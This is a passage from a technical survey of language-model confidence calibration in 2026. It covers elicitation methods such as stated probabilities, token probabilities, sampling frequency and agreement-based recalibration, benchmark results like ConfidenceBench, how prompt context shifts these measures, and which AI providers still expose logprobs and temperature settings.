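To fix this, they first teach the model to give a wider range of numbers. They sample 50 replies per question and give each reply a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 replies are correct, the success rate is 0.6, so correct replies get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3. The average target is still 0.6. They then train the model on a sample with the same number of replies for each target value. When this training came first, five reward-based methods had lower calibration error and better discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

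This only helps developers who can train the model. For a closed model, a prompt can at least describe the consequences of a wrong answer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that announced a payoff of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the model's confidence in its answer, answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p) exceeds 0.4, or when p is above 0.7. The prompt also contained general principles about truthfulness and humility, so the payoffs may not fully explain the results.

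On questions about lesser-known facts, the ECE of GPT-5 mini's stated confidence fell from 0.172 to 0.104. But as with recalibration, the better-calibrated numbers didn't bring a better ranking of the answers. When the model chose which questions to skip, 35.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 32.3% when a simple rule skipped the same share of questions by withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence.

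### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested stated probabilities on 15 larger commercial models. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 four-option questions, which the authors keep private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 questions of each type:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down.
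- Calculations in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Looking up a word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Each model had to reply with a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and was told in the prompt that 25 means a random guess. Every model answered all the questions three times. Refusals and unreadable replies counted as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions.

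They compare the models with a baseline that guesses at random and always states 25%. It is right a quarter of the time, so its expected Brier score is

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Five of the 15 models scored worse, and the table lists them below four of the better ones. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the Brier score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its probability for every answer. For accuracy a, that score is a(1 − a).

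| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
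| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The random baseline is an odd standard of comparison, because a model that is right 69% of the time and always states 69% has a worse Brier score (about 0.21) than the baseline, even though it is perfectly calibrated and far more useful than a random guesser. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the baseline, but by less than its own score varied between runs, and its stated probabilities were informative, since they beat a constant answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities were about as good as a constant 69%. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than a constant answer. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions.

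Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about equally often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE was more than twice as high. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower Brier score before rounding. The authors therefore call Opus the best calibrated, although GPT-5 Standard had a marginally lower ECE. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right, with a Brier score of 0.105 and an ECE of 0.053, which was lower than any model's ECE.

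Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of numbers, and its answers were right more often when it gave a higher one, so the clustering that Xiong and colleagues found isn't inevitable. It was underconfident on all four question types. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually gave 25% but were right more often than that. One person wrote all 200 questions, and nobody outside the project can inspect them, so the exact ranking may not carry over to other tasks.

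### One estimate or five

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, studied how stated probabilities change when the model gets new information. Each item has a short description of a scene, a claim about it and a sentence that makes the claim more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water festival nearby. Jhang asked for the claim's probability with and without the extra sentence, in separate calls, using two versions of the prompt. In one, Jhang asked for a single number, and in the other for five estimates with weights that sum to 1, then used the weighted average.

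| | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B | gpt-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of 5% or less or 95% or more, one estimate | 29.6% | 42.0% | 25.2% |
| The same, five estimates | 4.3% | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| Average movement in the expected direction, one estimate | 18.6 points | 20.0 points | 25.3 points |
| The same, five estimates | 10.7 points | 6.3 points | 22.8 points |

Asking for five estimates removed most of the extreme answers from the two small models, but it also made them much less responsive to the new information. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol lost little responsiveness. Even when asked for one estimate, the two small models often didn't respond to the new sentence. Depending on the model and the kind of sentence, 16% to 29% of their probabilities stayed exactly the same, compared with 8% to 9% for gpt-6.1-sol.

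The wording of the evidence also mattered. Introducing it with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the average movement by 2.0 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.8 for OLMo-2-7B and 5.4 for gpt-6.1-sol. More answers also moved in the wrong direction, up from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2-7B and from 9.2% to 11.7% for gpt-6.1-sol. Less trust in hearsay could explain the smaller average movement, but would not by itself explain the increase in wrong-direction movements.

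None of this shows which version is better calibrated. The dataset records only whether a sentence should raise or lower the probability, so there are no outcomes to compare the numbers with.

### Do "yes" and "no" add up to one?

A tool can test whether a model's probabilities are coherent without any outcome data. It asks for the probability of an event in one chat and the probability that the event won't happen in another, then checks whether the two add up to 1. The chats need to be separate because a model with its first answer in context can subtract that answer from 1.

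*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists failures by Gemini 2.5 Pro with a low reasoning setting. The model gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone who isn't a Democrat would win. It gave a 35% chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance of no such action. Rewording a question could also make its answers inconsistent. The model gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures".

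The paper calls such cases Dutch books, after bets that guarantee a loss. Someone who treats the two Taiwan probabilities as fair prices for tickets that each pay 1 euro if their claim is true would pay 0.35 + 0.88 = 1.23 euros for the pair. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she is certain to lose 0.23 euros.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often models fail. The best figures on that come from related tests. In the test of token probabilities by Li and colleagues described at the beginning, 41% of the pairs of opposite questions got a "no" both times. In Jhang's study, the prompt told the models to make the five weights sum to 1. The sum was within 0.05 of 1 in all replies from gpt-6.1-sol, 93–94% of those from Qwen3-8B and only 22–29% of those from OLMo-2-7B. This is an easier test, because the model writes all five weights in one reply.

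When the two answers disagree, the developer has to choose what the tool returns. For Taiwan, the direct answer is 0.35 and the negated question implies 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. Averaging these gives 0.235, while dividing 0.35 by the sum of the raw answers (0.35 + 0.88 = 1.23) gives 0.28. Coherence alone doesn't favour either method, so the developer would have to compare them on questions with known outcomes.

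### Ranges instead of single numbers

The tool could also report both ends, 0.12 and 0.35. *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single probability can't always describe a model's uncertainty. It distinguishes uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the probability itself. A model may give 0.5 both for a fair coin and for a tram vote it has no information about. That number is well founded for the coin, but a range such as 0.2 to 0.8 would be more informative for the vote. According to the paper, standard methods fail systematically on ambiguous questions, when a model learns from examples in the prompt, and when it assesses its own answers. The paper proposes prompts that ask for both kinds of uncertainty.

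A range is useful to a tool with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, the tool can accept a claim with a range of 0.76 to 0.80 and ask a person to review one with a range of 0.55 to 0.95, even though a single number might have been similar for both.

However, ranges are harder to test than single numbers, because the Brier score requires one number per answer. A developer could check whether 60% to 80% of the claims given a range of 0.6 to 0.8 come true, but a model that always gives a range of 0 to 1 would pass every such check. The test therefore also has to reward narrow ranges. The model states the ends of a range just as it states a single number, so they may cluster in the same way. The Venn–Abers method instead derives its two probabilities from questions with known answers.

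### Asking the same question many times

A tool can also ask the question repeatedly and use an answer's sampling frequency as its probability, which is 0.7 if seven of ten runs answer "Saturn". This requires randomness in the model's replies, and some providers don't let a tool control that randomness. Xiong and colleagues also describe varying the prompt between runs, by rephrasing the question or adding a misleading hint to see whether the model changes its answer.

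When answers are free text, the tool must first decide which ones count as the same. Tian and colleagues used another language model to decide whether "Saturn" and "the planet Saturn" match.

Ten runs can only give multiples of 0.1, and the result is subject to chance. If the model gives an answer with probability p in each run, the standard error of the frequency over n runs is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With ten runs, the standard error of an answer's observed frequency is 0.16 if the model's true probability of giving that answer, p, is 0.5, and 0.14 if p is 0.7. The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, and reducing it to 0.05 there takes 100 runs. Ten identical answers don't show that the model always gives that answer, because a model that gives it 74% of the time will still give it in every run in about one of every 20 sets of ten.

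Xiong and colleagues also combined counting with stated confidence. They divided the total confidence of the runs that gave the chosen answer by the total confidence of all runs. Suppose three runs answer "Saturn" with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and two answer "Jupiter" with 0.6 and 0.8. The plain frequency of "Saturn" is 3 / 5 = 0.60, and its confidence-weighted frequency is 2.6 / 4.0 = 0.65.

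More runs reduce the random error but can't correct a mistake that the model repeats every time. Tian and colleagues' TruthfulQA results suggest that such repeated mistakes are common with popular misconceptions. The sampling frequency had an ECE of 0.451 for GPT-3.5 and 0.445 for GPT-4, and using 20 runs instead of ten made no meaningful difference for GPT-3.5.

For forecasts, the sampling frequency can also differ from the model's estimate. If a model's best estimate for the tram vote is 0.7, "yes" is the sensible one-word answer in every run, so the frequency may be 1. To get the probability of an event, a tool should therefore ask for a number in each run and average the numbers.

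### Calibrating from agreement between answers

Asking every question many times takes a lot of compute. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a method that needs only two answers per question to fit the correction, and one answer per question after that. The method doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

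The method starts from a raw score, such as the average token probability of the first answer, and records whether the second answer agrees with the first. It pools these records over questions with similar scores, because one record is weak evidence about a single question. If 200 questions have a score near 0.9 and the second answer agrees in 140 of them, the method turns 0.9 into 0.70. It fits this mapping with isotonic regression, using agreement in place of correctness. Another version first trains a small model to predict agreement from the language model's internal state, then recalibrates that prediction in the same way.

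Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions. They used 1,000 questions per dataset, 400 for fitting and 600 for testing. The table shows averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability of the final answer | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
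| Token probability of the whole reply | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| The same, recalibrated on agreement | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Trained score (five answers per question), recalibrated on agreement | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Sampling frequency over 100 runs | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Trained and recalibrated on known answers | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Recalibrating the token probability on agreement cut its ECE by about two thirds but, as usual, didn't improve the ranking. The 100 runs were much better at separating right from wrong answers, at roughly 100 times the cost per question. Stated probabilities did badly even with the best of ten prompts. Tian and colleagues found the reverse. The number of runs can't fully explain the difference, since doubling it had no meaningful effect on GPT-3.5. The choice of models is a likelier explanation, because Tian and colleagues mostly used large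 commercial chat models. A developer can't assume that either result holds for a different model.

With enough questions, the method's probabilities are guaranteed to match the rate of agreement, but they match the rate of correct answers only to the extent that the rate of agreement does. In the tests, how closely those two rates matched depended on the subject. The ECE of the sampling frequency was 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on factual questions, perhaps because a model's calculation mistakes vary from run to run while it repeats the same factual mistakes.

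As with the Venn–Abers method, the guarantee fails when the kind of question changes. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the correction on one set of mathematics problems and applied it to another, the recalibrated token probabilities had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw ones. The trained score, which here used two answers per question, did better, with an ECE of 0.095.

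## One answer measured under different prompts

Which elicitation method works better can depend on the prompt as well as the model. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared stated probabilities with token probabilities. In 8 of 20 cases, the better method switched when they changed only the text before the answer.

### Three contexts for the same answer

Kim and Kang asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for short answers to questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects of MMLU. This gave 20 combinations of model and dataset, which they call settings, with 734 to 1,155 usable answers each. They used the prompt from Tian and colleagues that asks for a guess and a probability. They then held each answer, its stated probability and its label as right or wrong fixed, placed the answer after different texts, and measured the probability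 the model gave to the answer's tokens.

Suppose the question is "Which planet has the most moons?" and the model replied "Saturn" with a probability of 0.9. The contexts are:

- The bare context, where the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's message starts with "Saturn".
- The "Answer" slot, where the user's message is the question alone, and the model's message starts with "Answer: Saturn".
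- The "Guess" slot, where the user's message is the original request for a guess and a probability, and the model's message starts with "Guess: Saturn". The model wrote its answer in this context.

The stated probability stays at 0.9 throughout, so any change in the gap between the two methods comes from the token probability. The table compares the bare context with the "Guess" slot.

| | ECE | AUROC |
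|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the methods in the bare context | 0.304 | 0.145 |
| Average change in the gap in the "Guess" slot | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Settings where the 95% interval of the change excludes zero | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Settings where the better method flips | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The change is about as large as the gap. The last row counts only flips that the confidence intervals support. Without this condition, which method is better flips in 8 settings for ECE and 13 for AUROC.

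The average token probability was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the "Guess" slot. About 49% of the answers were correct, leaving out TruthfulQA, so the same answers look underconfident in the bare context and overconfident in the "Guess" slot. A tool with a threshold of 0.5 would reject most of them using the bare-context probabilities and probably accept most of them using the "Guess" probabilities.

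### Why this is more than a change of scale

With the "Guess" slot, the AUROC of the token probability rose in all 20 settings, from an average of 0.568 to 0.757. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the slot changed their order as well as raising the probabilities. The stated probability has an AUROC of 0.702, between these two averages.

For AUROC to change, the order of some right and wrong answers, ranked by probability, must change. Suppose a right answer has a token probability of 0.10 in the bare context and a wrong one has 0.20, while in the "Guess" slot they have 0.90 and 0.60. No recalibration that preserves order can produce this change.

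Kim and Kang also tested recalibration directly. With isotonic regression fitted and tested in the same context, the Brier score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the "Guess" slot. When they fitted the correction in one context and applied it in the other, the score rose by 0.124 in the bare context and 0.149 in the "Guess" slot, to about 0.32 in both. That is worse than the 0.25 a tool would get by always answering 0.5. Platt scaling did just as badly in the bare context, but its score rose by only 0.049 in the "Guess" slot.

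### Which part of the prompt matters

The "Answer" and "Guess" slots differ both in the user's message and in the word before the answer. To separate the two, Kim and Kang combined four user messages with both words and scored the same answers in all eight versions:

| User's message | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Average probability after "Answer:" | Average probability after "Guess:" |
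|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Original prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Original prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

Most of the improvement comes with the instruction to give only a short guess. The word before the answer matters when the question stands alone, but hardly at all once that instruction is included. After "Guess:", asking for a probability raises the average token probability by 0.07 and leaves the ranking almost unchanged. The effects depend on the order of the edits, so Kim and Kang don't assign a fixed share of the change to each part of the prompt.

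A likely explanation is that a chat model may answer a bare question with a full sentence. "Saturn" then gets a low probability as the first word, even if the model would name Saturn later in the sentence. The probability of such openings varies between questions, which would disturb the ranking.

This would also explain why milder changes have little effect. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with ten wordings of an instruction to give only the answer. On two of their datasets, when the answer kept the same meaning across wordings, its token-based confidence typically varied by 5 or 6 percentage points and its stated confidence by 1 or 2.

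The main comparison used answers that the models chose in the "Guess" slot, which naturally have high probabilities there. Kim and Kang therefore repeated the test with answers that the models gave to the short-guess instruction. The gap still changed by 0.181 for ECE and 0.161 for AUROC, so the choice of answers explains at most part of the effect. The token probability ranked these answers best in the prompt that produced them, with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.730 in the "Guess" slot and 0.573 in the bare context.

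### Larger models, base models and multiple choice

Four larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, showed changes at least as large as those in the main test. In base models, the average change in ECE was about half as large, at 0.140, and AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. The base-model results are less certain because these models often did not follow the requested format, and most answers from three of the five were lost.

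The effect was also much smaller when the prompts listed the answer options for SciQ and MMLU and the models replied with a letter. The ECE gap changed by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it changed by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. The same method always had the better AUROC under both prompts. Both prompts asked for only a letter, which fits the finding about the short-guess instruction. Tools that ask yes/no or multiple-choice questions resemble this version more than the main experiment, so the changes should be smaller for them, but the Qwen3.5-9B results are a reason to check.

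All these questions were in English and had short factual answers. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long conversations or models that reason before answering, so the size of the effect on a forecast from a commercial reasoning model is unknown.

### What a comparison should report

According to Kim and Kang, no context is a neutral baseline. They ask anyone who compares stated and token probabilities to report:

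- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answers
- the full prompt for reading the token probability, including the chat template and the place where the answer starts
- that the token probability and the correctness label both belong to the model's own answer
- the way of combining the probabilities of several tokens
- the rule for marking an answer correct, and the answer format
- a ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE, and the details of the ECE calculation
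- confidence intervals for the gap, naming a better method only where they exclude zero
- the source and exact wording of any answer that someone else supplied for the model to rate.

Some of these seemingly minor items change the result. Outside TruthfulQA, accepting only exact matches lowered accuracy from 49% to 39%. In the bare context, the lower accuracy was closer to the token probability and further from the stated probability, so the ECE gap moved by 0.181 in favour of the token probability. In the "Guess" slot, where both methods were already overconfident, the gap moved by only 0.005.

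Stated confidence also depends on the exact wording of a supplied answer. On TriviaQA, it averaged 11 points higher across models for the standard form of a correct answer than for the first alternative form on the dataset's list.

Published comparisons don't always give these details. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies and found that 11 of the methods came with an explicit description of the context. By their reading, nine of the 15 took the probability from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and the other six took it from one that did.

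### The model's own answer and the user's

Stated probabilities also depend on where the answer appears. In the study mentioned at the beginning, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and put each of the four options into either the model's message or the user's. They asked the model how likely that option was to be correct, using P(True), a percentage, or a scale of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The models were the smaller and larger chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

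| Method | Extra confidence in the model's own message | ECE, model's message | ECE, user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Seven phrases | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The extra confidence varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 1.5 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 35.4 points in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The direction was the same on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU without options. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.2 was also more confident, by 7.6 to 22.2 points depending on the method.

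Moving the answer from the model's message to the user's reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. The confidences in the four options should sum to 100%. Depending on the method, they summed to between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the model's message, and to between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is right. Their design can't fully establish this, because the follow-up question said "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the wording changed along with the position. The models also had to rate every option as their own, including options they would never have chosen.

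An experiment with answers that models actually gave avoids the second problem. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer with the first one either visible or replaced by "xx". Seeing the first answer raised the model's confidence in it, based on token probabilities, by 21 points. The model also changed its answer less often, 13.1% of the time instead of 32.5%. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, Gemma changed its answer about as often whether the first one was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). This is good evidence that attribution matters, at least for whether this model keeps its answer.

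A model can also favour its own answer without being told who wrote it. In Kim and Kang's data, models stated 4.4 points more confidence in their own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave their own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct answer. Hiding the author in a new chat therefore won't reliably expose a mistake the model would make again.

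### What this means for a tool

A calibration result is specific to the prompt as well as the model. A developer should store the full prompt and chat template with the test results, and repeat the test and refit any recalibration after changing either. If the tool uses the token probability to decide whether to show the model's own answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading that probability under the prompt that produced the answer. If the tool checks answers from elsewhere, the developer should calibrate it on answers from the same source. A tool that asks for confidence in a second call can put the answer in the user's message, but the result for the larger Llama model shows the benefit may be small.

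The test should also include the parser. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open models with five versions of each prompt. With one paraphrase, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence in fewer than 5% of its replies on three of five datasets, although most other combinations of prompt and dataset worked well. The paper also asked five models to reason before answering but kept a parser that read only the first character. Measured accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 80% to 14%. Forcing the models to add a final letter to the same replies raised it to 81%.

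## What each provider lets a tool read and set

An elicitation method works only if the provider supports it. Reading token probabilities requires logprobs, and how often an answer appears across repeated samples depends on the temperature, which controls randomness. Several providers have removed logprobs, the temperature setting, or both from their newer models, especially models that reason before they answer. A tool may then use another method or another model to get its numbers and still return them in the same format.

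### Provider support in November 2026

According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to its current models, developers have to remove temperature and logprobs from a request unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it replies, is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of these models, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so a tool can't use temperature or logprobs with either.

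*Model Providers*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the best available account for some of the other providers. It is part of the documentation for Inspect, the institute's software for running the same test on models from many providers. For Google, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) describes the logprobs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* covers the temperature setting of a newer model.

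In the table, "user report" marks entries that rest on posts in a provider's forum. A developer should test anything marked "unconfirmed" with a real request.

| Provider | Logprobs | Alternatives per token | Can a tool set the temperature? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, only at effort "none"; not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 on GPT-5.4 (user report); unconfirmed for GPT-6 | Only where logprobs are available | OpenAI, November 2026 |
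| Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No, from API version 2026-10-21 | UK AISI, November 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI; not Gemini 3 models (user report) | 1 to 20 on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not on Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores it | Dong, July 2025; Google, 2026 |
| Meta | No (Muse Spark) | None | Unconfirmed | UK AISI, November 2026 |
| xAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |
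| DeepSeek | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |
| Moonshot | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No (Kimi K3) | UK AISI, November 2026 |
| Mistral | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |

With OpenAI's models, a tool can use reasoning or token probabilities, but not both in the same request. For a question that needs several steps of reasoning, the tool can still use the stated probability or the sampling frequency. The loss may be small, since Kumaran found that token probabilities had no advantage over stated confidence in reasoning models. The restriction matters more to a developer who has already fitted a recalibration to token probabilities and wants to move to a stronger model.

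### OpenAI's logprobs from GPT-5 to GPT-6

In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one participant traces the restriction on logprobs back to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 extended it to developers who had been using ordinary chat models. The person who started the thread had used logprobs to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents, and lost access to them when switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

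OpenAI restored logprobs in November 2025 with GPT-5.1, which introduced the reasoning effort "none" and used it by default. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept temperature, logprobs and top_p (a setting that limits the choice to the most likely tokens) only at effort "none". A request with any of these settings produces an error at any other effort and on the original GPT-5 models.

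Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes logprobs going missing without an error to warn the developer. A user sent "Hello!" to GPT-5.1 at effort "none" and asked for logprobs, first with a free-text reply and then with structured output, which makes the reply follow a fixed format. The free-text reply came with nine logprobs and the structured one with an empty list. GPT-5.2 did the same in the user's tests, while GPT-4.1 returned logprobs with structured output too.

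A yes/no tool is likely to use this combination because structured output makes the answer easy to parse. The tool then gets a valid "yes" but no probability. Depending on how the developer handled an empty list, the tool might stop, ask the model for a stated probability, or insert a fallback value.

Asking for alternatives caused further trouble. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user tested four models through the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface, which needs one parameter to turn logprobs on and another to set the number of alternatives. When the user set only the number, all four models replied normally but returned no logprobs. When the user set both, GPT-5.1 worked with up to five alternatives, the most the user tried, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error at two or more. Another participant later got GPT-5.4 to work with 20 alternatives,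 but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

A tool that receives only the chosen token's logprob can't normalize, because it doesn't know how much probability the other answer had.

OpenAI then changed the default reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-5.5, released on 24 April 2026, uses medium effort unless the request sets another level. A user reports in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that a request that sets a temperature but no reasoning effort works on GPT-5.4 and fails on GPT-5.5. If OpenAI's rule for the earlier models still applies, a request for logprobs would fail for the same reason. A tool should therefore always set the reasoning effort itself.

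GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so developers can't get logprobs from them. OpenAI advises developers who used "none" on an older model to use "low" on these two. Those who need logprobs can instead choose one of the three GPT-6 models that still offer "none".

OpenAI's models may support different settings when accessed through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure's documentation from May 2026 lists temperature and logprobs as unsupported on reasoning models. It makes no exception for reasoning effort "none", although it confirms that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept that setting. A developer who moves a working tool from OpenAI to Azure should test whether Azure still returns logprobs.

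### Google's logprobs from launch to Gemini 3

Google offered logprobs on some models before it officially announced them, but users had little success getting them. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported hitting a daily limit after three calls. Another reported getting an error from several Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models because they didn't support the feature.

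Logprobs officially launched on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, on 16 July 2025, when Dong, a developer relations engineer at the company, published a guide to them. A tool could ask for between 1 and 20 alternatives per token. Dong's example asks Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. It combines logprobs with structured output, unlike the GPT-5.1 request above. The illustrative result has logprobs of −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", or probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004.

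Dong suggests accepting a label only when its probability is above a threshold such as 90%, or sending it to a person when the top two logprobs are close. Either rule can be useful, but the guide doesn't compare the probabilities with the share of correct labels. After post-training, the probabilities may be well above the accuracy, as with GPT-4, so a developer would need labelled examples to find out how often labels above a 90% threshold are correct.

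Around 24 October, apparently in 2025, requests for logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash began to fail in the Gemini API, Google's simpler interface for developers. According to *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, the same code had worked the day before, and users found no announcement of the change. Logprobs still worked with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and one user got them from Gemini 2.5 Pro by switching to Vertex AI.

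By April 2026, Vertex AI was affected too. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly started rejecting requests for logprobs. One said that Gemini 2.5 had stopped working too. The Gemini 2.5 failure seems to have been temporary or limited to some users, because in a later thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt got logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from either of the newer models, on Vertex AI or in the Gemini API.

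J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision, and was told that it was "WAI" ("working as intended") and that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs. The reply sounds official, but it gives no reason and is weaker evidence than documentation.

Even when a Gemini model supports logprobs, a tool can read them only through certain interfaces. The documentation of Pydantic, a Python library that can call Gemini, limits logprobs to Vertex AI and to replies that arrive all at once. A user reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer Interactions API has no fields for logprobs. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error from the interface that lets software written for OpenAI call Gemini, and a reply confirmed that the interface didn't support logprobs.

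Google restricted temperature more gradually. It advised against changing the setting in Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the model still accepted it, according to users in *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and top_k (the number of tokens the model can choose from). Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores these settings if they are left in, so a developer who sets temperature to 0 for repeatable answers gets ordinary random sampling and no error.

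### How a tool's numbers can change while its format stays the same

If a tool returns only an answer and a probability to another program, such as "yes, 0.84", that program can't tell how the tool obtained the number or which model produced it. The Inspect documentation contains several examples of changes that this format would hide.

**Temperature.** Anthropic's API rejects temperature, top_p and top_k from version 2026-10-21, which the company's Python package uses from release 2.0. A tool that calls the API directly may start to fail after a package update. Inspect leaves the three settings out of the request and logs a warning, so the run continues with Anthropic's own sampling. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also has fixed sampling, and Inspect doesn't send it a temperature either.

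A change in sampling temperature can substantially change the result of a tool that counts answers. Suppose a model answers in one token and says "yes" with probability 0.70 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, its log-odds are divided by 0.5, which raises the probability to 0.84. If the developer calibrated the tool at 0.5 and the provider now samples at 1, the average result drops from 0.84 to 0.70. A program that uses this result to accept claims above a threshold of 0.75 would then usually reject a claim it used to accept, even though the model is the same.

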